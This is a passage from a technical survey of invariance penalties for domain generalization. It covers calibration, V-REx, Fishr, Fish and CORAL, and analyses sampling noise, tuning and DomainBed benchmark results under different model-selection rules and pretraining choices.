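The framework also excludes Colored MNIST, because it assumes that the rest of the image carries no further information about the label once the core factors are known. In Colored MNIST, the colour is assigned from the label after the random flips, so the colour does carry further information.

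### Calibration across domains

The causal graph in Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, does allow for features like colour. It includes causes of the label, effects whose relation to the label is stable, and effects whose relation to the label varies by domain. In their example of predicting lung cancer, smoking is a cause, an infection visible on an X-ray is a stable effect, and the marks that technicians put on X-rays are an effect that varies by hospital.

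They connect invariance to calibration, the property that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. A classifier $f$ that outputs the probability of label 1 is calibrated on every domain if

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X)=\alpha,\ e] = \alpha$$

for every output $\alpha$ that occurs in domain $e$. If a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to a group of patients, and 85% of them are ill in one hospital but 95% in another, the features behind that output probably have an unstable relation to illness. The colour rule in Colored MNIST fails this test, because it outputs 0.85 where the true frequencies are 0.90 in A and 0.80 in B.

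A classifier that is calibrated on every training domain is also invariant, because examples given the same output then have the same frequency of label 1 in every domain. Conversely, if that frequency is the same across domains but differs from the output, replacing the output with the frequency calibrates the classifier in every domain without raising its squared error in any of them. Calibration does not guarantee accuracy, however. When label 1 is equally common in every domain, a model that always outputs that share is perfectly calibrated, so the training objective must also include the average risk, as it does in V-REx.

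Calibration is stricter than IRMv1 because it imposes one equation per output value in each domain, whereas IRMv1 imposes one per domain. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* gives an example in which shape predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in every domain, while colour does so 80% and 75% of the time in the two training domains and 10% in the held-out one. With squared error, a predictor that satisfies the single-factor condition exactly has a held-out loss of 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the shape rule. Wald and colleagues show that calibration rules out this predictor and leaves only the shape rule and the constant prediction.

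Requiring calibration in both domains does not remove the balanced use of colour and texture. That classifier outputs 36/37 when both features point to label 1 and 1/2 when they disagree, and these outputs match the frequencies in both A and B. Two domains are again too few. For Gaussian features and a linear classifier, Wald and colleagues prove that calibration on more than $2d$ domains in general position forces the weights on $d$ spurious features to zero, so two spurious features require five domains. For a regression with causal inputs, they need more domains than there are spurious features, and at least three more domains than there are causes.

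Calibration error on the training domains was also a useful warning sign of poor accuracy on a new domain. Wald and colleagues trained 100 models each with ERM, IRM and their own calibration penalty on Colored MNIST. The average calibration error on held-back data from the training domains had a correlation of −0.92 with accuracy on the held-out domain, compared with −0.59 for the IRMv1 penalty.

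Wald and colleagues retrained the top layers of finished models on real data with the calibration penalty. For ERM models, this raised worst-region accuracy on the FMoW satellite images from 32.6% to 44.2%. On Camelyon17, where the task is to find tumour tissue in images from an unseen hospital, it raised accuracy from 66.7% to 75.8%, although the original models' results varied by 14 points between runs. Recalibrating the outputs on pooled validation data, without retraining, already reached 71.2%. In a two-class task, this recalibration can only move the threshold between the classes, so about half of the gain on Camelyon17 came without any change in the model's features. Wald and colleagues treat their theorems, which cover linear models with unlimited data, as a motivation for the method and not as a full justification.

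## Estimating and tuning the penalties during training

The conditions in the previous section apply to exact risks, gradients and covariances. Training uses only estimates of these quantities, usually from a few dozen examples per domain, which the network may already have memorized. Whether a penalty helps therefore also depends on the batch size, how closely the network fits its training data, and when and how strongly the penalty is applied.

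### Sampling noise in small batches

In Colored MNIST, the rule that uses only colour has error rates of 0.10 in domain A and 0.20 in domain B, so the variance that V-REx penalizes is 0.0025. The error rate on a batch of $n$ examples varies around the true rate $R_e$ with variance $R_e(1-R_e)/n$. On average, this scatter widens the squared gap between the domains:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac14(\hat R_A-\hat R_B)^2\Big] = \tfrac14(R_A-R_B)^2 + \frac{R_A(1-R_A)+R_B(1-R_B)}{4n}.$$

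With 32 examples per domain, the last term is $(0.09+0.16)/128 \approx 0.00195$, nearly as large as the true variance. With 25,000 examples, the batch size in the original IRM experiments, it is about 0.0000025.

The shape rule has no true variance, but its error rate of 0.25 scatters more than either of colour's. Sampling noise therefore shrinks the difference between the two rules, and V-REx needs a larger $\beta$ before its objective favours shape:

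| Examples per domain | Expected variance, colour | Expected variance, shape | $\beta$ above which shape wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 0.0025 | 0.000004 | 80 |
| 128 | 0.0030 | 0.0007 | 89 |
| 32 | 0.0045 | 0.0029 | 131 |
| 8 | 0.0103 | 0.0117 | None |

With 12 or fewer examples per domain, shape has the larger expected penalty, so no $\beta$ favours it.

Networks train on cross-entropy, where sampling noise mainly penalizes confident predictions. If a rule with a single cue gives its predicted class log-odds of $a$, its loss takes two values that differ by $a$, so the sampling term in the penalty grows with $a^2$. At $\beta = 10{,}000$ and 32 examples per domain, a network that uses only shape minimizes the expected V-REx objective with log-odds below 0.01, compared with 1.10 for ERM. With 25,000 examples per domain, the optimal log-odds are 0.92. A large penalty weight on small batches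 can therefore suppress the correct rule along with the spurious one.

Other penalties that square a difference have the same bias. In the two-weight model of Colored MNIST, the true squared distance between the domain gradients at the best shape rule is 0.0056, and batches of 32 add about 0.019 to it. Fishr's formula gives an unbiased estimate of each domain's gradient variance, but the squared difference between two such estimates is too large on average. For CORAL, if both domains have the same distribution of 2,048 uncorrelated normal features with variance 1, one batch of 32 from each domain gives DomainBed's version of the penalty an expected value of about 0.13. A true shift of 0.36 standard deviations in the mean of every feature would give the same value without sampling noise.

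Fish avoids this bias because it uses the inner product of gradients from two independent batches. The errors in the two gradients are unrelated, so their product is correct on average, although it still fluctuates. The same approach would work for V-REx if we drew two independent batches from every domain, computed the risk gap between domains once with each set of batches, and multiplied the two gaps instead of squaring one.

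### Averaging over recent batches

Fishr reduces the noise by keeping a moving average of each domain's gradient variances, $\bar v^t = \gamma\,\bar v^{t-1} + (1-\gamma)\,v^t$, where $v^t$ contains the variances computed at step $t$. If the network did not change between steps, $\gamma = 0.95$ would cut the sampling variance as much as averaging 39 independent batches. Because the network does change, the average also includes variances from earlier versions of the model.

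Ramé and colleagues tested the moving average on Fishr and added it to the risks in V-REx. They chose settings by test-domain validation. The table gives accuracies in percent for Colored MNIST with the reversed domain held out, and for OfficeHome averaged over its four styles:

| Method | Colored MNIST, no average | Colored MNIST, with average | OfficeHome, no average | OfficeHome, with average |
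|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 55.2 | 59.9 | 65.7 | 65.5 |
| Fishr | 34.0 | 58.9 | 67.5 | 68.2 |

ERM reached 28.7% and 66.4%. On Colored MNIST, the gain for Fishr is far larger than the standard errors of about 4 points, but the gain for V-REx is not. On OfficeHome, averaging slightly improved Fishr's accuracy and lowered V-REx's. Ramé and colleagues suggest that averaging matters when the shift between the training domains is slight and the batch is too small to reveal it. In line with this, Fishr did not need averaging in the IRM setup, which uses batches of 25,000.

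The ablation may also have changed the penalty's strength. Gradients flow only through the newest batch, which has a weight of $1-\gamma$ in the average. To compensate, Ramé and colleagues divide the average by $1-\gamma$ before matching it, and they state that this makes the gradient's strength independent of $\gamma$. But the penalty squares the result, so a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ remains in the gradient, which is 20 at $\gamma = 0.95$. Some of Fishr's gain on Colored MNIST could therefore come from a stronger penalty rather than less noise.

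### When the network fits its training data

A large network can push the loss on every training example close to zero. Suppose a binary classifier's predicted probability is within $\delta$ of the true label on every training example, and the head's features are $\pm1$. Each domain's cross-entropy is then at most about $\delta$, and each example's gradient for a head weight is at most $\delta$ in size. This limits the penalties for two domains:

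- The V-REx variance is at most about $\delta^2/4$.
- The IGA penalty is at most $\delta^2$ per weight.
- The Fishr penalty is at most about $\delta^4/4$ per weight.

For $\delta = 0.01$ these limits are 0.000025, 0.0001 and 0.0000000025. Fishr's penalty shrinks fastest because it squares a quantity that is already a squared error. Large penalty weights delay the effect but do not prevent it. For example, V-REx reweights the domains. With two domains at $\beta = 10{,}000$, a risk gap of 0.00001 changes their weights by only 5%. Fish's inner product shrinks too. CORAL's penalty still has an effect because its formula contains no prediction errors, but it has the weaknesses of a penalty that doesn't use labels.

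This problem is easy to miss on Colored MNIST. A quarter of its labels don't match the digit's shape, and ERM reaches only 86% to 87% training accuracy in the standard setup, so many examples still have large errors and gradients. A pretrained network is much more likely to fit every example when the training data are photographs with clean labels.

Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) prove in *Malign Overfitting* that fitting all the training data can rule out invariance. In their model, the label $y$ is $\pm1$, and the inputs are Gaussian with mean $y\mu_c + y\theta\mu_s$. The core direction $\mu_c$ is the same in every domain, while the strength $\theta$ of the spurious direction $\mu_s$ varies between −1 and 1. The learner has data from two domains and far more input dimensions than examples. Several invariance criteria, including the equal risks of V-REx, then amount to ignoring $\mu_s$.

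The theorem states that for suitable signal strengths and dimensions, each of the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

1. A two-stage algorithm that does not always fit all the training data finds a classifier with an error below any chosen target, whatever $\theta$ is at test time.
2. A simple average of the training examples, each multiplied by its label, classifies all of them correctly with a margin.
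3. Every learning algorithm whose classifier fits all the examples with such a margin has an error of at least 50% at some value of $\theta$.

In so many dimensions, a classifier learned from the data behaves like a weighted sum of the training examples. To fit the first domain with a margin, it must give substantial weight to that domain's examples, each of which contains the spurious direction at full strength. The classifier then depends on $\mu_s$ at least as much as on $\mu_c$, so a test domain with $\theta = -1$ cancels or reverses its predictions.

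A classifier that uses only $\mu_c$ would also fit the training data, but no algorithm can reliably pick it out from the other perfect fits. The proof covers linear classifiers and assumes the core signal is weak enough relative to the spurious one. It is relevant to the penalties because, in the paper's simulations, several popular methods for removing spurious features fit all the training data.

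Computing the statistics on examples that the network does not train on can keep them informative. *Sampling and Loss Weights in Multi-Domain Training* (2025) uses a temporary holdout set to estimate the mean and variance of each domain's loss, then sets the domains' training weights from these estimates. The estimates take little computation, but the method's own parameters can be hard to tune, according to the paper. The method minimizes a bound on generalization error rather than equalizing the risks, but V-REx could also estimate its risks on a holdout set.

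### Warm-up and the penalty weight

A penalty applied after the network has fitted the training data is ineffective, while one applied too early can stop the network from learning useful features. IRM therefore used a two-stage schedule, with a low penalty weight at first and then a sudden jump. The settings came from a random search of 50 trials, which also covered the network's width, learning rate and weight decay. The V-REx and Fishr experiments on Colored MNIST reused this schedule unchanged, although their penalties have different scales.

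For DomainBed, Ramé and colleagues drew Fishr's settings at random:

| Setting | Default | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | 1,000 | 10 to 10,000, uniform on a logarithmic scale |
| Moving average $\gamma$ | 0.95 | 0.90 to 0.99 |
| Length of warm-up, in steps | 1,500 | 0 to 5,000 |
| Examples per domain, photographs and drawings | 32 | 8 to 45 (8 to 32 on DomainNet) |
| Examples per domain, digit datasets | 64 | 8 to 512 |

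Every run lasts 5,000 steps, so in one hyperparameter draw out of ten, the penalty acts for fewer than 500 steps. Fishr has three more hyperparameters than ERM, so its 20 draws must cover a larger space than ERM's 20.

Fishr's mean accuracy over the seven datasets barely changed, from 70.8% to 70.7% with test-domain validation, when Ramé and colleagues raised the upper limit for $\lambda$ to 100,000. Accuracy changed more on individual datasets. It rose from 86.9% to 87.5% on PACS and fell from 53.6% to 52.2%, below ERM's 53.0%, on TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from camera traps.

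The warm-up also had a small effect. Without the moving average, it raised Fishr's mean accuracy from 58.6% to 59.8% on Colored MNIST and left it at 67.5% on OfficeHome.

Too large a penalty weight causes underfitting, as Ramé and colleagues warn for Fishr. Because V-REx also penalizes differences in label noise, it can make predictions equally bad everywhere, even on the less noisy examples, according to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*.

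### Conflict between the penalty and the average risk

After a warm-up with plain ERM, the network is near a minimum of the average risk, so almost any step that lowers the penalty raises that risk. In *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022) found that the gradients of the ERM loss and the penalty conflicted in this way for several methods and a range of penalty weights.

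The first problem is that the penalty weight needs extensive tuning. A penalty that is too weak does not enforce invariance, and one that is too strong keeps the network from learning some useful patterns.

The second problem is that no penalty weight $\lambda$ selects some good compromises between average error and risk variance. A model is Pareto optimal if no other model is at least as good on both terms and better on one. In Colored MNIST, the colour rule has an average error of 0.15 and a risk variance of 0.0025, and the shape rule has 0.25 and 0. Suppose a third model has 0.21 and 0.0015. It is Pareto optimal among the three, but it never has the lowest weighted sum. The colour rule has a lower sum when $\lambda$ is below 40, and the shape rule does when $\lambda$ is above 40. At $\lambda = 40$, the third model's sum is 0.27 and the other two models' sums are both 0.25.

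PAIR trains with ERM first, then recomputes the weights of the loss terms at each step to approach a preset balance between them. With the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties combined, it reached 69.2% accuracy on the held-out domain of Colored MNIST, compared with 65.8% for the same combination with fixed weights and 68.6% for V-REx alone. On a variant in which IRMv1 is known to fail, the figures were 83.7%, 81.6% and 82.9%. Adaptive weights therefore improved the combination, but the gain over V-REx alone is within the spread of the runs. The preset balance must also be chosen, and the default puts preferences of $10^{10}$ and $10^{12}$ on the two penalties against 1 for the average risk.

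*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* similarly argues against fixed weights in adversarial training, where a model has to withstand deliberately altered inputs. The right weight depends on the model, the loss and the dataset, and transfers poorly between tasks. The alternative is to treat the penalty as a constraint and update its weight during training according to how far the model violates the constraint. This improved performance in the thesis's experiments.

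Recent work on domain generalization has mostly kept the weighted sum of the loss and the penalty, or addressed a conflict other than the one between them. *DSP-Reg* (2026) adds a penalty with a fixed coefficient $\lambda$ to the ERM loss that is strongest for weights whose sensitivity varies most between domains. *Gradient-Guided Annealing for Domain Generalization* (2025) addresses disagreement between the gradients of different domains during training.

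### Computing cost

V-REx adds almost no overhead, because ERM already computes every example's loss and the penalty uses only each domain's average. CORAL also works from a single pass, but it forms a covariance matrix for each domain, with about 4.2 million entries for a ResNet-50's 2,048 features. Fishr adds at most 7% to ERM's time and memory on PACS and DomainNet. Its moving average stores one number per head weight for each domain, or about 3.5 million numbers for DomainNet's five training domains.

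IGA takes much more compute when it covers the whole network. A direct implementation needs one backward pass per training domain to obtain the domain gradients, and one more to differentiate the distance between them. Ramé and colleagues put its training time at about $m+1$ times that of ERM for $m$ training domains, or four times on PACS. Restricting the penalty to the classifier head reduces the compute.

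The direct Fish objective also requires second derivatives, although the number of domain pairs is no obstacle. Shi and colleagues use the identity

$$2\sum_{i<j} g_i\cdot g_j = \Big\|\sum_i g_i\Big\|^2 - \sum_i\|g_i\|^2,$$

which needs only one sum over the domains. The Fish algorithm makes $m$ ordinary forward and backward passes in sequence, one per domain, hence Ramé and colleagues' estimate that it takes $m$ times as long to train as ERM.

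That estimate is most accurate when a GPU takes about as long to process a small batch as a large one. A Fish iteration processes the same number of examples as an ERM step that pools the $m$ batches, so the true factor should be lower when the GPU is already fully loaded. Fish also has to store a second copy of the weights.

Tuning multiplies all of this computation, since every setting in a search requires a complete training run. Krueger and colleagues tested V-REx on only the four DomainBed datasets that require the least computation because their computing resources were limited.

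## DomainBed: the penalties against tuned empirical risk minimization

In many of the experiments described so far, the researchers chose their own tuning rules. Krueger and colleagues tuned V-REx on the test set of Colored MNIST, for example, and Xie and colleagues reported the best test accuracy of each run. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed in 2020 to remove such differences. This software testbed trains every method on the same image datasets, with the same networks and number of tuning attempts.

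### Datasets, networks and search

DomainBed holds out one domain at a time, trains on the other domains of that dataset, and averages the accuracy over the held-out domains. Its seven datasets have 31 domains in total:

| Dataset | Domains | Images | Classes | What differs between domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 3 | 70,000 | 2 | Link between colour and label |
| Rotated MNIST | 6 | 70,000 | 10 | Rotation of the digits, from 0 to 75 degrees |
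| PACS | 4 | 9,991 | 7 | Photos, art, cartoons, sketches |
| VLCS | 4 | 10,729 | 5 | Source of the photographs |
| OfficeHome | 4 | 15,588 | 65 | Art, clip art, product pictures, photographs |
| TerraIncognita | 4 | 24,788 | 10 | Location of the camera trap |
| DomainNet | 6 | 586,575 | 345 | Six styles, from photographs to quick drawings |

The two MNIST datasets use a small convolutional network. The other five use a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, with a new last layer. Training adjusts all of the ResNet-50 except its batch normalization layers, which rescale features using statistics of the current batch. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz froze those layers because batches from different domains have different statistics.

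Training on the five real datasets also applies random crops, flips and colour changes, and turns 10% of the images grey. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe such augmentation as removing features, since a network cannot rely on features that keep changing. ERM in DomainBed therefore already gets some of the invariance that a penalty is supposed to add. DomainBed does not augment the MNIST images, because the designers know which feature varies between domains, and random rotations, for example, would teach the network the invariance being tested.

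For each method and held-out domain, DomainBed draws 20 random configurations of the learning rate, batch size and other settings, including method-specific ones such as a penalty weight. It runs this search three times, each with new configurations, initial weights and data splits. The standard errors therefore include variation from the search, which error bars over random seeds alone leave out. The three searches require training 60 networks per method and held-out domain, or 1,860 per method over all 31 domains. The first study compared nine methods and trained 45,900 networks, including those for a selection method that needs extra runs.

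### Choosing one of the twenty models

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz treat the choice of hyperparameters as part of the learning problem, because it requires an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data. They call a method incomplete if it doesn't specify how to make this choice. DomainBed sets aside 20% of each domain for selection and offers three rules:

- Training-domain validation picks the model with the highest accuracy on the pooled 20% splits of the training domains. This assumes that training and test examples follow similar distributions.
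- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation trains one model per training domain, each without that domain, and measures its accuracy there. It picks the configuration with the best average and retrains it on all the training domains. This assumes that training and test domains come from a common population of domains.
- Test-domain validation picks the model with the highest accuracy on the 20% split of the held-out domain. To limit how much the search can learn from that domain, each configuration gets one evaluation, after a fixed number of training steps.

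The first release gave these averages over the seven datasets, in percent:

| Selection rule | ERM | Best of the other eight methods |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0 | 67.2 (CORAL) |
| Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation | 63.8 | 64.7 (MMD) |
| Test-domain validation | 68.9 | 69.4 (MMD) |

No method beat ERM by as much as one point under any model-selection rule. ERM also beat the best published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them, with 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS and 67.5% against 65.5% on OfficeHome. They attribute this to the larger network, the augmentation and careful tuning, and on Rotated MNIST to using more of the data. They add that other methods might also improve with the same techniques.

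The quality of the baseline matters far more than the differences the penalty papers measured. On PACS, ERM scores 15 points higher in DomainBed than in Krueger and colleagues' comparison, a gap thirty times V-REx's lead in that comparison.

Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation gave the worst results, although it looks like a natural fit for domain generalization. Colored MNIST accounted for 2.5 of the 3.2 points that ERM lost relative to training-domain validation. When domain A is held out, the training domains are B and the reversed domain. A network trained only on B follows colour and classifies 10% of the reversed domain correctly, while one trained only on the reversed domain classifies 20% of B correctly. A network that has learned nothing scores 50% on both, so cross-validation tends to select configurations that barely train. ERM scored 46.0% with A held out and 46.6% with B held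 out, close to guessing.

### Scores of the penalties

The first release did not include V-REx, Fish or Fishr. Ramé and colleagues later published DomainBed scores for 18 methods, including all three. The two tables below give the relevant scores in percent. They omit Rotated MNIST, where all of these methods score between 97.5% and 98.0%, but the averages cover all seven datasets.

With training-domain validation:

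| Method | Colored MNIST | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.5 | 77.5 | 85.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 66.6 |
| IRM | 52.0 | 78.5 | 83.5 | 64.3 | 47.6 | 33.9 | 65.4 |
| V-REx | 51.8 | 78.3 | 84.9 | 66.4 | 46.4 | 33.6 | 65.6 |
| CORAL | 51.5 | 78.8 | 86.2 | 68.7 | 47.6 | 41.5 | 67.5 |
| AND-mask | 51.3 | 78.1 | 84.4 | 65.6 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 65.5 |
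| Fish | 51.6 | 77.8 | 85.5 | 68.6 | 45.1 | 42.7 | 67.1 |
| Fishr | 52.0 | 77.8 | 85.5 | 67.8 | 47.4 | 41.7 | 67.1 |

With test-domain validation:

| Method | Colored MNIST | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.8 | 77.6 | 86.7 | 66.4 | 53.0 | 41.3 | 68.7 |
| IRM | 67.7 | 76.9 | 84.5 | 63.0 | 50.5 | 28.0 | 66.9 |
| V-REx | 67.0 | 78.1 | 87.2 | 65.7 | 51.4 | 30.1 | 68.2 |
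| CORAL | 58.6 | 77.7 | 87.1 | 68.4 | 52.8 | 41.8 | 69.2 |
| AND-mask | 58.6 | 76.4 | 86.4 | 66.1 | 49.8 | 37.9 | 67.5 |
| Fish | 61.8 | 77.8 | 85.8 | 66.0 | 50.8 | 43.4 | 69.1 |
| Fishr | 68.8 | 78.2 | 86.9 | 68.2 | 53.6 | 41.8 | 70.8 |

Ramé and colleagues base their claim of state-of-the-art performance on test-domain validation, where Fishr has the highest average and beats ERM on all five real datasets. With training-domain validation, CORAL has the highest average and Fishr ties with ERM on PACS.

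### Taking the averages apart

Under training-domain validation, V-REx averages one point below ERM across the seven datasets. The deficit comes entirely from DomainNet, where V-REx scores 33.6% and ERM 40.9%. On the other six datasets, V-REx averages 70.9% or 71.0%, depending on rounding, and ERM 70.9%. The standard error on DomainNet is 2.9 points for V-REx and 0.1 for ERM, so the three hyperparameter searches for V-REx gave very different results, and at least one probably found no good setting.

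Fishr's 2.1-point lead over ERM under test-domain validation similarly comes mostly from Colored MNIST, where an 11-point gap contributes 1.6 of those points. Without that dataset, the averages are 71.1% for Fishr, 71.0% for CORAL and 70.5% for ERM.

The next table shows each method's gap to ERM in points. The figure after the ± sign is a standard error, computed from the published errors on each dataset as if they were independent:

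| Method | Training-domain validation | Test-domain validation | Test-domain validation, without Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | −1.2 ± 0.6 | −1.8 ± 0.9 | −3.7 ± 1.0 |
| V-REx | −1.0 ± 0.5 | −0.5 ± 0.6 | −2.1 ± 0.6 |
| CORAL | +0.9 ± 0.3 | +0.5 ± 0.2 | +0.5 ± 0.2 |
| Fish | +0.5 ± 0.3 | +0.4 ± 0.5 | −0.2 ± 0.5 |
| Fishr | +0.6 ± 0.4 | +2.1 ± 0.2 | +0.6 ± 0.2 |

CORAL is the only penalty whose lead over ERM exceeds two standard errors in every column. Fishr's lead does so only with test-domain validation, and Fish's never does. But three repeats give only a rough estimate of a standard error, and when 17 methods are compared with ERM, a few would probably appear to beat it by luck.

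The differences between the two sets of published scores are another reason for caution. Under training-domain validation, ERM averaged 67.0% in the first release and 66.6% in the later scores, a change about as large as the leads of Fish and Fishr. That change alone raises Fish's lead over ERM from the 0.1 points Shi and colleagues reported to 0.5. MMD's average under test-domain validation fell further, from 69.4%, the best in the first release, to 66.9%, mostly because its DomainNet accuracy dropped from 39.8% to 23.5%.

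### Why training-domain validation misses the invariant model

Colour misleads ERM in only one of the three held-out domains in Colored MNIST. With domain A held out, the training data come from B, where colour agrees with the label 80% of the time, and from the reversed domain, where it agrees 10% of the time. Colour then barely predicts the label in the pooled data, so ERM learns shape without any penalty. ERM scores 71.7% with A held out, 72.9% with B held out and 10.0% with the reversed domain held out, for an average of 51.5%.

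Under training-domain validation, the penalties do no better on the reversed domain, with 10.2% for V-REx and 10.1% for Fishr. The selection rule causes this failure even if the search contains a good model, because colour predicts the label more accurately than shape on validation images from A and B, as it does on the training images. The rule therefore rejects the shape model whenever the 20 candidates include one that has learned colour.

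Test-domain validation reverses the preference. Ramé and colleagues used it in their moving-average experiments, where Fishr was 30 points more accurate than ERM on the reversed domain. Combining the Fishr and IGA penalties gives 66.3% on that domain with test-domain validation but 10.1% with training-domain validation. The penalty thus makes a shape-based model available, but validation still has to select it. Each point on the reversed domain adds 1/21 of a point to the benchmark's average, so Fishr's advantage there accounts for 1.4 points of its 2.1-point overall lead over ERM.

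ARM has the best score on Colored MNIST under training-domain validation, at 56.2%. It adapts to the test inputs when it makes predictions, and Ramé and colleagues point out that this uses information from the test domain.

The rule has a milder version of the same bias on photographs. Several models can be equally accurate on the training domains and behave very differently elsewhere, which researchers call underspecification. Ramé and colleagues argue that selecting by training accuracy then favours weak penalties, since a model trained with a strong penalty loses some training accuracy by design. They suggest selecting by calibration on the training domains instead, which would need no test data. In Wald and colleagues' experiments on Colored MNIST, calibration error on the training domains predicted accuracy on the held-out domain.

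### Is test-domain validation legitimate?

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report results with test-domain validation but do not consider it a valid benchmarking method, because domain generalization by definition excludes any data from the test domain. They note that without a limit on access to that data, one could simply train on it. They ask researchers to label results from test-domain validation clearly and never to compare them with baselines tuned in another way.

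Ramé and colleagues consider it the more realistic setting because, in their view, nobody would deploy a model without first checking it on some labelled examples from the new domain. Those examples also show how much invariance is useful. If a correlation from the training domains still holds in the new one, the search will choose a small penalty weight, and Fishr will behave like ERM. If the correlation hurts, the search will choose a large weight. *Moment Alignment* reports its main results this way for the same reason.

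*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) takes a position between the two. It accepts that using a few labelled examples from deployment is reasonable, but points out that choosing a model with them uses the target domain, so the result is no longer generalization to an unseen domain. It therefore calls benchmarking domain generalization "contradictory", although it grants that researchers need some way to track progress.

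The size of the validation sets weakens the argument from practice. DomainBed's 20% split of a held-out domain averages about 500 labelled images for PACS, 4,700 for Colored MNIST and almost 20,000 for DomainNet. Someone with 4,700 labelled images from the reversed domain could train on them and reach about 90% accuracy by predicting from the reversed colour, compared with 58.9% for Fishr. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz similarly argue that the easiest way to build a classifier for cartoons is to collect a small labelled set of them.

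However, the search uses those images only to pick one of 20 trained models. When the candidates differ by tens of points, as on Colored MNIST, 50 labelled images would probably be enough to pick a good one, while training a good model on them would be much harder. The argument from practice is therefore strongest where the shift is severe and weakest for the small differences on photographs. With 500 validation images and an accuracy of 87%, sampling error alone is about 1.5 points, more than the gap between most methods on PACS.

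Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, measured how much test-domain selection adds to accuracy. They trained on three domains of a dataset and tested on the other three. The best test accuracy among all configurations exceeded that of the model chosen on training-domain data by 0.07 to 1.26 points on DomainNet and NICO++, a collection of 88,866 photographs grouped by background or conditions, such as grass, water or dim light. Choosing one configuration for all three test domains together cut this advantage by 35% to 79%, because a single configuration cannot suit every domain as well as separate choices can. They recommend evaluating each trained model on several test domains. An advantage of one point is as large as most of the gaps between methods, which supports Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's rule against mixing results from the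 two selection methods.

The same rule matters for tuning done before a benchmark run. Yu and colleagues note that a researcher can narrow the hyperparameter ranges after seeing test results, and the search will then look like ordinary training-domain validation.

### What ImageNet pretraining contributes

Yu and colleagues also question whether DomainBed measures generalization from the training domains at all. The ResNet-50 was pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs, and some held-out domains consist of similar photographs. To separate the effect of pretraining from that of the training domains, they compared ordinary fine-tuning with linear probing, which freezes the pretrained network and trains only a new last layer. Both used plain ERM.

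On OfficeHome, linear probing, which trains only the final layer, reached 67.9% against 65.5% for fine-tuning, a gap about as large as CORAL's lead over ERM on the same dataset. On PACS, the two were about level when photos were held out, at 97.7% and 97.4%, but linear probing reached only 45.9% on sketches, compared with 77.1% for fine-tuning. In most cases, the more a domain resembled ImageNet, the better linear probing did relative to fine-tuning. In tests on four photographic or artistic domains, Yu and colleagues also found that accuracy rose as they froze more layers.

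A penalty could therefore improve its DomainBed score by keeping the network closer to its pretrained state. To reduce this effect, Yu and colleagues replaced the pretrained weights with self-supervised ones, trained on ImageNet images without their labels. Linear probing then lost its advantage. With MoCo-v2 weights, it scored 43.4% on OfficeHome, while fine-tuning scored 57.3%. The new weights still come from ImageNet photographs, so some of the overlap remains.

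They then reran ten methods, including ERM, CORAL, Fishr and IRM but not V-REx or Fish. The changes went beyond the pretraining. They searched 10 configurations instead of 20 and reran only the best one with new seeds, so their error bars leave out most of the luck of the search. They tripled the training length on DomainNet to 15,000 steps, because the training loss had not yet converged at 5,000. They replaced TerraIncognita, whose results fluctuate strongly, and the MNIST datasets with NICO++, and held out two domains at a time on the two datasets with six domains. They kept training-domain validation. The averages over five datasets, in percent, were:

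| Method | Old protocol, ResNet-50 | MoCo-v2 weights, ResNet-50 | MoCo-v3 weights, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.6 | 65.7 | 71.8 |
| IRM | 67.5 | 65.5 | 71.6 |
| CORAL | 70.9 | 67.8 | 71.9 |
| Fishr | 70.2 | 65.4 | 71.8 |
| SWAD | 72.9 | 69.0 | 73.8 |

ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, a newer type of network than the ResNet. SWAD averages the network's weights over many training steps to reach a flat region of the loss and uses no cross-domain penalty.

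Fishr went from third place to eighth with the MoCo-v2 weights and to sixth with the transformer. CORAL kept its lead over ERM with the ResNet-50, where it gained 5.3 points on OfficeHome, but the lead shrank to 0.1 points with the transformer. SWAD beat ERM by 2.0 to 3.3 points in all three comparisons. Yu and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on DomainNet and NICO++, the only datasets large enough. The resulting ranking of methods correlated at 0.26 with the old protocol's ranking and at about 0.6 with the two new ones, which supports their case for self-supervised weights.

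The new protocol also casts doubt on the low DomainNet scores in the older tables. IRM had trailed ERM by 7 points on DomainNet, but in the rerun with MoCo-v2 weights, IRM scored 39.1% and ERM 39.3%. MMD rose from 23.4% to 39.3% after Yu and colleagues lowered the range of one of its hyperparameters, because its training loss did not decrease with the original range. V-REx may also have trailed ERM on DomainNet because of short training and an unsuitable range of penalty weights, but the rerun did not include V-REx, so this is untested.

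### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons have not given V-REx, Fish or Fishr a dependable lead over ERM, and CORAL's lead has not held up everywhere. The comparisons also use different versions of the protocol, mostly to save compute:

- *Gradient-Guided Annealing for Domain Generalization* keeps DomainBed's data splits and model selection on five datasets but takes a different search space from earlier work, because the original search requires too much computation.
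- *Moment Alignment* tries 5 configurations per method instead of 20 and fixes the batch size. The paper considers this fair because the limit applies to every method. But a short search probably favours ERM over Fishr, which has more settings to tune.
- *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) uses a ResNet-50 on the five real datasets, with training-domain validation and 15,000 steps on DomainNet.

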